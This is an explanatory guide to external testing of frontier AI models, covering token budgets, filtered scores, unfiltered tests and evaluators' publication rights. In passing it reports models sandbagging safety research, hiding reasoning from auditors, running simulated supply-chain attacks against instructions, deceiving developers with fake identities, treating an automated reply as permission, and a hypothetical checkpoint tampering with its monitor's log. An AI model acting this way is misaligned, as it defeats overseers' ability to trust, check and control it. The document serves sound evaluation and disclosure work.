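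Using fewer tokens per run would allow more runs, but a run may then stop before the failure appears. According to OpenAI, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score there was a lower bound.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports similar effects elsewhere. About 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated corporate attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks about two hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million, that length rose to 14 hours, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have badly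 underestimated the danger.

More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

The tester therefore has to choose between long runs, which tests of dangerous skill usually need, and many runs, which are needed to find rare misbehaviour early in a task. Suppose she has a budget of 500 million tokens, enough for ten runs of 50 million or 200 runs of 2.5 million. If a model breaks into the practice network in 20% of long runs but never in short ones, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one break-in with the ten long runs. If instead the model does something destructive in the first few minutes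 of 1% of all runs, her chance of seeing it at least once is 87% with the short runs and only about 10% with the long ones.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the score has stopped rising. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attack works once in 50 runs at $10 each, a success costs $500. A criminal who expects to steal more than that could find the attack worthwhile despite its 2% success rate.

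Testers can save some runs by stopping early where the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a free tool that does this by tracking the precision of each estimate. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without noticeably changing the scores. Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, since a long series of zeros can look like a settled result. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It will probably save less in a search for rare failures, but the money it saves on other parts of a test can help fund that search.

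### When the model changes during a test

A 30-day test also relies on the model staying the same throughout. If the vendor fixes the fault after day 10, the tester can't find it in the remaining 20,000 attempts, and her chance of seeing a failure falls from 95% to 63%. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through and she finds nothing, she has 15,000 clean attempts on each version. She can then put each version's failure rate below 1 in 5,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 she could have claimed for a single model.

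Some vendors offer snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that a customer can request by name. OpenAI describes them as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but in early September 2026 its list for Astra contained only "gpt-6-astra", with no dated version. That name may have always referred to the same model, but a customer couldn't confirm this from the name alone. Even with a fixed snapshot, the product can change because the vendor can change the safety filters around it.

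The model name returned with each answer reveals only the substitutions that the vendor labels. To look for unlabelled changes, a tester can send the same control questions every day, at random times among the real ones. Suppose she uses 200 harmless but borderline questions, which costs about $12 a day with Astra. If the model refuses 20 one day and 40 the next, the difference is nearly three times what chance alone would typically produce. She can compare the length and accuracy of the answers in the same way.

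A single odd day is weak evidence. If she treats any result with a 5% chance of occurring by accident as a warning, she has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. She should repeat the controls before concluding anything, then ask the vendor. A confirmed shift means something in the product changed, but the cause could be the model, its instructions or a filter.

A tester's controls should include questions from the field she is testing. When Anthropic quietly limited Claude Fable 5 on requests about building frontier models, general questions would not have revealed the change. No set of controls within her budget would reveal that a rare failure had dropped from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

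She should also test every subject throughout the period. If she tests biology in the first two weeks and cybersecurity in the last two, a model change in between could look like a difference between the subjects. If she tests both every day, she can compare the results from before and after the change and, if necessary, discard either set without losing a whole subject.

A contracted evaluator can ask for more protection, such as advance notice of changes and continued access to the version she started with. Charnock and colleagues note that others also need stable access to the same model to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and they recommend automated monitoring of how a vendor's API behaves. For a customer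 without an evaluation contract, the practical minimum is to publish the test dates, the model names the API returned and the results of the daily controls.

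## Safety filters: telling a safe model from a blocked request

The odds of finding a rare failure depend on how many attempts reach the model. On a filtered service, the filter blocks many of them, and a bigger testing budget doesn't solve the problem because the same kinds of question keep getting blocked. If a tester gets no dangerous answers, the model may be safe, or the filter may have stopped her questions before they reached it.

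### Four outcomes that can look alike

Suppose an external tester asks a hosted model about a hazardous laboratory procedure and gets no usable answer. A filter may have blocked the request, the model may have refused it, or the vendor may have sent it to a weaker model that didn't know the answer. The model being tested may also have tried to answer and got it wrong. Only this last outcome is direct evidence about what that model knows.

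How easily a tester can tell a safe model from a blocked request depends on the vendor. Anthropic labels blocked requests. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models have returned empty answers because of content restrictions, and a tester can also mistake an empty answer for a technical fault.

| Outcome | What the tester can see | What it can pass for |
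|---|---|---|
| Block by a filter | Anthropic: a label, usually with the policy area. Gemini: sometimes an empty answer | A refusal or a lost connection |
| Refusal by the model | Ordinary text that declines to help, with no special label | A block, or a lack of knowledge |
| Diversion to another model | Anthropic's API: the name of the model that answered. OpenAI, for GPT-5.3-Codex: the name in the request logs, with a notice at first only in one trial tool | Poor performance by the tested model |
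| Inability | A wrong or vague answer | Caution |

A tester using Anthropic's API can leave diversion off, so that a flagged request ends in a labelled block. But the vendor decides what to label, and Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 had no label at first.

In tests of agents, a safety monitor can also interrupt a run. OpenAI put monitors on all agentic uses of GPT-6 Astra, including evaluations. According to OpenAI, the monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts high-risk activity. An interrupted run looks like a failed one in a log that records only success or failure.

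A model can also hold back on a task. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

### Bounds on a filtered score

Suppose the tester asks 200 questions about hazardous knowledge, once each. The filter blocks 120 and the model refuses 60. The model answers the remaining 20, 4 of them correctly. She could report 2% (4 of 200) or 20% (4 of 20), but neither figure measures what the model knows.

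The model's underlying ability could lie anywhere from 2% to 92% on these results. Of the 200 questions, it answered 4 correctly and 16 wrongly, and the other 180 got no answer because of a block or a refusal. If the model knew none of the unanswered questions, its true score would be 4/200, or 2%. If it knew all of them, the score would be 184/200, or 92%.

The width of that range is U/N, the share of questions without an answer. A larger test with the same proportions doesn't narrow it, so with 2,000 questions the range would still run from 2% to 92%. The upper end also assumes that the 16 wrong answers reflect the model's full ability. If the model gave some of them on purpose, its ability could be above 92%.

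The 20% score would be a fair estimate only if the answered questions were typical of all 200, which is doubtful because a filter that checks answers as well as questions may stop a correct set of instructions and let a useless one through. Suppose a model would answer 120 of the 200 questions correctly without the filter. If the filter lets through only 1 in 30 of those correct answers and 1 in 5 of the wrong ones, the tester sees 4 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. These are the same results she got before, but this model's real score is 60%.

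If a tester doesn't notice that some questions were diverted to another model, the range looks narrower than it is. Suppose the vendor diverts 40 of the 120 flagged questions to a weaker model instead of blocking them. The weaker model refuses 10, answers 27 wrongly and gets 3 right. A tester who doesn't record which model answered counts 7 correct answers and 150 unanswered questions, for a range of 3.5% to 78.5%. The upper bound has dropped by more than 13 points, although she has learned nothing more about the model she was testing, so diverted questions belong with the unanswered ones.

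### How studies count blocked answers

The same 200 results can support very different headlines, depending on how the tester codes the blocks and refusals.

| Coding choice | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Blocks and refusals count as wrong | 2% correct |
| Blocks left out, refusals count as wrong | 5% correct (4 of 80) |
| Blocks and refusals left out | 20% correct |
| Blocks and refusals both count as refusals | 90% refused |
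| Everything except a correct answer counts as safe | 98% safe |

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a system's apparent safety comes from its filter. They could count blocked requests exactly because they ran the filtering themselves and each block replaced the model's answer with a fixed sentence. They used another model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. They tested one filter with two downloadable models, using 100 requests per test. The filter accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of all refusals, depending on the setting.

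In the middle setting, the filter read what the user had sent. It blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The 99% resulted from the evaluators' choice to give the filter a plainer version of each request than a real filter would receive. The filter then blocked 98 requests, leaving only two for the models. All three settings would have the same description in a results table.

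The same study also compared two systems that declined 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The filter produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's, although the totals make the systems look almost equally safe. If the second system's owner replaced its model with a more compliant one, the filter might offer no protection.

Zhang and colleagues also tested hosted models. To allow for filtering by the vendors, they counted every empty answer as a refusal. This is reasonable when measuring whether harmful text gets out, but a study of how well a model has learned to refuse would then count the vendor's blocks as the model's own refusals.

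Sharshar and colleagues asked models to classify jokes in English and Arabic as harmful or safe. When a Gemini model returned nothing because of content restrictions, they recorded its verdict as "harmful", a choice they call conservative. A blocked request therefore counts as a correct answer if the joke is harmful and as an error if it is safe.

An invented example shows how much a model's results can depend on how researchers handle empty answers. A model is asked to classify 100 harmful jokes and 100 safe ones, and a filter empties its answers to 30 of the harmful jokes and 10 of the safe ones. The model classifies 35 of the remaining harmful jokes and 80 of the remaining safe ones correctly. Its detection rate for harmful jokes is 65% if researchers count empty answers as "harmful", 50% if they leave them out, and 35% if they count them as errors. Overall accuracy is nearly the same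 with the first two methods (72.5% and 71.9%), so readers who see only the accuracy wouldn't notice which one the researchers used.

### Which claim the score supports

OpenAI's distinction between capability, safeguard and comparison claims helps interpret these numbers. The 200-question test is nearly worthless as evidence of capability because it leaves a range of 90 points.

The 2% result is much better evidence about the safeguards than about the model. It measures how often someone who put these questions to the product got a correct hazardous answer, regardless of whether the filter or the model stopped the rest. But it applies only to people who ask directly. OpenAI says a test of safeguards should match the attacker it is meant to represent, up to the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. A list of direct questions would not have revealed the universal jailbreak that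 AISI's experts found when they tested GPT-5.5, which worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.

Blocked and refused questions also make it hard to compare two models' abilities. Suppose a rival's filter blocks only 20 of the same 200 questions, and the rival's model refuses 60 and answers 120, getting 24 right. The rival's product gave six times as many correct hazardous answers, which is a valid comparison of the two products. But the rival model's underlying ability could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, which falls entirely within the first model's range of 2% to 92%, so these results don't show which model knows more.

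OpenAI advises evaluators to state whether refusals affected a capability result and how many samples the refusals compromised. For the first model, that number would be 180 of 200. Reporting the 120 filter blocks and 60 model refusals separately would be more useful, because a vendor can loosen a filter quickly without retraining the model.

### What each remedy adds

The best remedy is to test the same questions on less protected versions of the model. Suppose the vendor agrees, and the tester gets these results:

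| Version | Blocked | Refused | Answered | Correct | Possible ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 120 | 60 | 20 | 4 | 2–92% |
| Filters off | 0 | 130 | 70 | 34 | 17–82% |
| Helpful-only model, filters off | 0 | 0 | 200 | 130 | 65% |

With the filters off, she can make claims about the model's own behaviour, including how often it refuses, and see what the filter contributed. The filter had blocked 120 questions, but the model would have refused 70 of them anyway. It would have answered the other 50, 30 of them correctly, so the filter prevented 30 correct hazardous answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a filter's share of the refusals does not measure the harm it prevents.

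The helpful-only model gives her a usable capability score because no results are missing. The 65% is still a lower bound, and she can't use it to describe how the released model behaves because the two models were trained differently. Comparing it with the first row, though, shows that the safeguards together cut correct answers from 65% to 2% for people who ask directly.

If the vendor won't remove the filters, it can at least report whether they blocked each request. A tester can then separate blocks from refusals and identify which layer needs work, but her estimate of the model's ability still ranges from 2% to 92%. The vendor could also set the filters to record their decisions without blocking anything. One run would then show both the model's answer to each request and whether the filters would have blocked it.

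A tester's verdicts are also more informative if she includes harmless questions on the same subjects. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a filter blocked all 100 harmful requests, but their figures imply that it also blocked about 78% of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. A second filter blocked 81 of the 100 harmful requests and only about 10% of the harmless ones. A test using only harmful requests would favor the first filter, even though a biologist might find it unusable. Ordinary customers can run this check wherever the vendor labels blocked requests.

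A tester who can read a model's reasoning may catch cases where it reaches the right answer and then gives a wrong one. She can also see whether the model treated a request as dangerous or misunderstood it. This helps her explain why particular answers failed, but she still can't score questions that a filter blocked before they reached the model.

A model's reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence of whether it held back. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading it. A suspicious passage is therefore still good evidence that a model held back, but auditors can infer less from the absence of one.

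### Tests with the safeguards removed

Organisations working on cybersecurity and biological safety tested GPT-5 both with and without its safety measures. OpenAI says the purpose was to probe the model's underlying capabilities. Testing both ways is the right method, but OpenAI's account gives no scores for either condition, so readers cannot tell how much difference the safeguards made.

AISI has published more about GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before public release. Models had recently attacked real systems during security tests, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same when asked only to complete an evaluation. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra's actions had no effect on real systems. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers because they are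 meant to block the behaviour it wanted to measure.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

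With the filters on, AISI might have seen interrupted attacks without knowing how many Astra would have finished. The result describes what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, which doesn't fit neatly under any of OpenAI's three claims. OpenAI acknowledges that its guidance doesn't settle how outsiders should test such tendencies.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI also reports contrary evidence in its system card. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in everyday programming than in a security exercise that rewards breaking into systems.

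Other protections can hide flaws in the same way as a filter. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI at first thought the product's other security measures would stop attackers from exploiting them. After further analysis, CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

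### When an unfiltered result overstates the danger

When filters are removed, readers can make the opposite error and take a result for the bare model as a description of the product. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

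AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models, so differences in filtering can't explain the gap between them. The results are good evidence of what the models can do and how they compare, but they aren't evidence that a paying customer could get Astra to do the same. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged".

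The test differed from a real attack in other ways too. Because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. A real attacker would first have to get in, then avoid or outpace the people defending the network.

Turning off account enforcement can have a similar effect. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI suspended its system for banning accounts and let the testers read its safety monitors' reasoning. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had these advantages. By the end of the project, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have gotten a real attacker banned.

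The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in stressing it. The vulnerability reports show where the safeguards could fail, but estimating how often an attacker could exploit those weaknesses before losing access would require a separate test with bans switched on. Likewise, nobody can convert Astra's 29.2% into a rate for the public product without knowing what share of those attacks the filters would have stopped. If they stopped 90%, about 3% of runs would still end in a completed attack, and if they stopped 99%, about 0.3% would.

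Results from tests without safety filters still matter to people outside the vendor. Users in vetted-access tiers get models with looser safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model with no filter. A vendor may also change its filters after the test. The public can use the unfiltered capability score to judge how much depends on the safeguards working.

### Why vendors withhold unfiltered models

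Vendors have stronger reasons to restrict versions with the safety filters turned off than almost anything else a tester might ask for. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to deal with people who use the model for attacks and with unauthorised action by the model itself. Turning the filters off weakens the protection against both.

The second danger has already occurred. AISI had disabled some safety filters in the July 2026 test where agents went after real targets. Unfiltered testing also takes effort to arrange, and OpenAI had to do custom work to give AISI its access in 2025.

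These are good reasons to control who gets an unfiltered model and where it runs, but they don't justify refusing every evaluator. AISI's simulated test of Astra shows that a tester can switch off the filters without putting real systems at risk. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside partners for higher-risk evaluations, which implies that some of this work will continue.

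A simulation doesn't help with hazardous-knowledge questions, because the answers could be dangerous. The vendor could instead run the tester's questions on a helpful-only model and return only the scores, so the tester would never hold the dangerous answers or the model's login details. But she would have to show the vendor her questions and trust its grading, so she should ask to inspect a random sample of the graded answers on the vendor's premises.

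## Getting findings published: confidentiality, vendor review and flaw reports

A tester who has confirmed a failure still has to tell the people it affects. A contracted evaluator usually needs the vendor's permission to publish, while an ordinary customer doesn't but has to work out whom to warn first.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it describes as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. The evaluator is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another, so the excerpts probably come from more than one kind of agreement, and a given evaluator's contract may contain only some of them.

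Confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research during the work. It also includes the terms of the agreement and the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means the evaluator's own results and reports. She may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI. Information is exempt if it was already public, she already had it, or she properly obtained it from someone else.

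A separate clause lets the evaluator use her work product in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves the publication in writing. Confidential information here includes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them.

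A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition also applies to individual versions and snapshots. If she tests a version in March and OpenAI releases it in April, her results no longer count as findings about a non-public model, but she still needs written approval under the same clause.

The excerpt about researchers is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also exempts noncommercial research results from a version OpenAI has made generally available, so a researcher bound only by this clause could apparently publish them without asking permission.

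OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But its agreements appear to give it broader power than this. The published excerpts contain no list of acceptable reasons for refusing approval and no deadline for a decision, though the parts OpenAI left out may set such limits.

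### A failure in a version that never ships

Suppose an evaluator working under these terms tests an early version of a model, checkpoint A, on 100 tasks while a monitoring program watches it. In 12 tasks, the model appears to alter the log that the monitor reads. She tells OpenAI, which retrains the model and releases only the new version, checkpoint B. She runs the same 100 tasks on B and finds no tampering.

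| What she wants to publish | Her position under the excerpts |
|---|---|
| The results for A, on the day B comes out | Confidential, so she needs advance written permission |
| The results for A, two years later | Possibly free, if her contract has the two-year limit and the results contain no trade secret |
| The clean result for B | Needs written approval as a "Supplier", but apparently not as a "Researcher" |
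| A statement that an earlier version failed and OpenAI fixed it | Still reveals a finding about A, so she needs permission |
| The contract terms that keep her silent | Confidential, except for those OpenAI has already made public |
| A new test of B, designed around A's failure | May count as using confidential information for a purpose other than the agreed work |

Waiting for a release doesn't help her, because A will never become public. If OpenAI approves only the clean result for B, readers will get a true statement about B but never learn that its predecessor, A, tampered with its own monitor.

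OpenAI could fairly reply that no customer will use A, and that vendors would share fewer early versions if evaluators published every fault in them. But A's failure affects how readers should interpret the result for B. By the rule of three, 100 tasks without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A reader who knew about A would take that possibility more seriously and might ask whether the retraining removed the behaviour or only made it rarer.

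The excerpts permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. They don't mention voluntary warnings to a regulator. Whistleblowing law might protect such a warning, depending on the country and the facts.

### Other vendors, and METR's early tests

Evaluators' contracts with other vendors are harder to compare. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees their terms. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and outsiders usually can't tell whether those assessors are allowed to discuss their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates evaluation projects partly on their independence, but relies on outward signs of it because the contracts are undisclosed.

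Evaluators have had even less freedom in the past. METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and also tested an early Claude model. METR later asked people not to call this work auditing, explaining that it was all done under non-disclosure agreements and that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also never saw the final version of GPT-4. METR's involvement therefore did not mean that the models had passed an independent check.

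METR got much better terms for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. Four large vendors could therefore protect their secrets without a veto over the whole text.

### Corrections, redactions and control of the conclusions

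A vendor that reads a draft can correct its facts, remove secrets or change the evaluator's conclusions, and these changes affect readers very differently. For example, the evaluator's draft on checkpoint A might describe the 12 failures and the method the model used, and conclude that the vendor's own monitoring would miss the tampering.

The vendor first points out that a fault in the test machine overwrote the log in two of the 12 cases. The evaluator checks, agrees and changes the figure to 10. This review for accuracy improves the report.

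A vendor may ask a researcher to redact the method from her report, since an attacker could copy it. Readers still learn what went wrong and how often.

Finally, the vendor asks her to replace her conclusion with a sentence about "opportunities to strengthen monitoring". Her conclusion contained no error and revealed no secret. If the vendor can insist on the change, it controls the conclusions, and readers no longer get an independent opinion.

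A vendor may present the third kind of request as one of the first two. It might call the red-teamer's conclusion inaccurate because it has since upgraded the monitor, or call the failure rate commercially sensitive because customers might leave. A contract that lets the vendor redact "commercially sensitive" material therefore needs to define that phrase.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the vendor a limited period to point out errors and a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let the vendor block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the test. Such a clause might persuade reluctant vendors to take part, but it would let them suppress the results that readers most need.

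Readers can look for signs of what happened during a review, though none of the signs is conclusive.

| What the vendor did | What a reader might see | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | A note of the corrections, or of the period allowed for them | Many reports omit this even when the review was proper |
| Redacted secrets | Marked gaps, with reasons and a statement on whether they matter | Some cuts leave no mark |
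| Controlled the conclusions | An approval clause, or findings that appear only in the vendor's system card | A softened sentence looks like ordinary scientific caution |
| Blocked the findings | A bare statement that a test took place | Readers may take it as a sign that the model passed |

METR acknowledged that even the Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers learn more from an explicit statement that the vendor had no right of approval, or from a published disagreement between the vendor and the testers. It also helps if someone independent has seen the full text. For example, METR read an unredacted document behind Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

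*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a panel of other evaluators examine findings the parties can't agree on. The vendor would not choose the panel, which is modelled on the expert reviews that Britain's financial regulator can order at a firm's expense.

### What evaluators' standards ask for

Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1 and has published its own practices. It withholds hazardous biological details and protected intellectual property, but says that developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". It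 also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

Readers can hold SecureBio to a public promise like this. The promise doesn't bind a vendor whose contract has different terms, so an evaluator needs to get the same rule into the contract.

Canada's industry department, ISED, has published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of government testing bodies. The guidance asks evaluators to be as open as possible. At a minimum, they should report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding dangerous test material, techniques that would help attackers, and questions that could end up in training data.

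ISED also advises evaluators to give different audiences different levels of detail. The table applies this advice to the test of checkpoint A, assuming the contract allows it.

| Part of the finding | Public | Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did, and how often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version, settings and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the model altered the log | General description | Details, under controls | Full details |
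| The test tasks | How she made them, with an invented example | A sample, if needed | Enough to reproduce the failure, with others held back |
| Her payment and ties to the vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The uncertainty can be large. After the correction, the model altered the log in 10 of 100 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 17%. Without that range, readers might treat a later result of 13 in 100 as evidence that the problem had got worse.

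ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the vendor, but doesn't specifically mention the vendor's right to approve the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting tests that addresses this problem more directly. Evaluators would state which legal or strategic constraints limited publication, who received the results at each stage, and whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it. An evaluator who had tested checkpoint A would need the vendor's permission to answer that last question fully.

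She should therefore negotiate the right to answer before she starts. The most useful publication terms are:

- A fixed period for the vendor's comments, after which she may publish.
- A closed list of reasons for redaction that excludes embarrassment and lost sales.
- The right to mark every redaction and say whether it affects her conclusions.
- The right to report the number and general type of failures in unreleased versions, at least once the vendor has fixed them.
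- Permission to publish the clauses that govern publication.

### Report, wait, publish

An independent tester can follow coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. She reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it (usually 90 days), and then publishes. She avoids revealing the flaw to attackers while the vendor works on a fix, and the deadline prevents the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. Unless she has joined a bounty or another programme with a confidentiality agreement, the vendor has no right to approve her text.

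A flaw report should allow the vendor to reproduce the failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version, the product or API through which the tester reached it, and the tester's location, because laws differ. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details, so the tester should add them, along with the date, the prompts and the number of attempts.

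A tester must not collect evidence in the usual way if a model produces sexual images of children, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it. Only one of the 12 channels gave guidance on this. A tester who expects to come across such material should get legal advice and find the right authority before she begins.

When the vendor announces a fix, the researcher should repeat the test. If a prompt used to work 20% of the time, 14 failed attempts in a row are good evidence that its success rate has fallen, because that would happen only about 4% of the time at the old rate. She should also try rewording the prompt, since the vendor may have blocked one phrase without fixing the weakness.

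A fixed waiting period suits some AI flaws better than others. A programmer can often repair faulty code in days, but removing a model's unwanted behavior may require retraining, which could take longer than 90 days. In such cases, the tester can publish a general description and withhold the working prompts. For other flaws, waiting does more harm than publishing. If a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose of a common medicine, publishing the flaw gives attackers little help and lets patients protect themselves, so the tester has a good reason to warn them early.

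### Flaws that reach only one vendor

The same prompt can defeat the safeguards of several vendors' models. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that works on models from four vendors, reports it to only one of them, and publishes it 90 days later, after that vendor has fixed the flaw. Attackers can then use it against the other three vendors' models, and those vendors have had no warning.

Longpre and 33 co-authors argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that this kind of gap is common. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, summarises their case that independent researchers lack both legal protection and a system for passing their findings to everyone affected. According to her summary, many therefore report nothing, while others tell just one developer.

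The FLARE-AI survey found practical reasons for this. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and some vendors use two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Of the 12 channels, 3 accept anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The table shows seven of the channels.

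| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | No | No |
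| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | No | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | Yes | Yes | No |

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A tester who finds a flaw affecting four vendors should therefore contact all of them at once and give them the same deadline, or ask CERT to coordinate. For a flaw that isn't a security problem, such as biased housing advice, she may have to contact each company herself.

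FLARE-AI is also the name of a tool that Longpre and colleagues built for this purpose. The tester fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. She can also download the report and send it herself. By default, the tool doesn't store reports centrally, where a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but its creators haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

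No one has measured how many flaws go unreported. The survey shows that reporting is awkward, and it notes that researchers have repeatedly asked its authors where to report flaws that affect several developers. This is good evidence that the problem exists, though the people who ask for help may not be typical of those who find flaws.

### Does the need for future access soften reports?

Contracted evaluators face a pressure that most independent testers don't, because they need the vendor's cooperation to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues argue that this may discourage findings or disclosures that could lead the vendor to withdraw their access. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may become close to the vendor's staff or hope to work for the vendor.

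The argument is plausible, but neither paper documents an AI evaluator who softened a report for this reason. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on evidence from other industries. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. At Boeing, 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the American aviation regulator perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. But those employees worked for the company they were checking, so their position was harder than METR's.

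Evaluators can point to their critical reports, such as METR's on the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. These show they can criticise a vendor in public, but not that they publish every criticism. Dated drafts would be better evidence. If evaluators deposited one with a third party before the vendor saw it, someone could later compare its conclusions with the published ones.

OpenAI replies that its payments don't depend on results and that some evaluators decline them. The reply doesn't address access, though. If an unpaid evaluator publishes a damaging report, the vendor could still invite someone else next time without having to give a reason.

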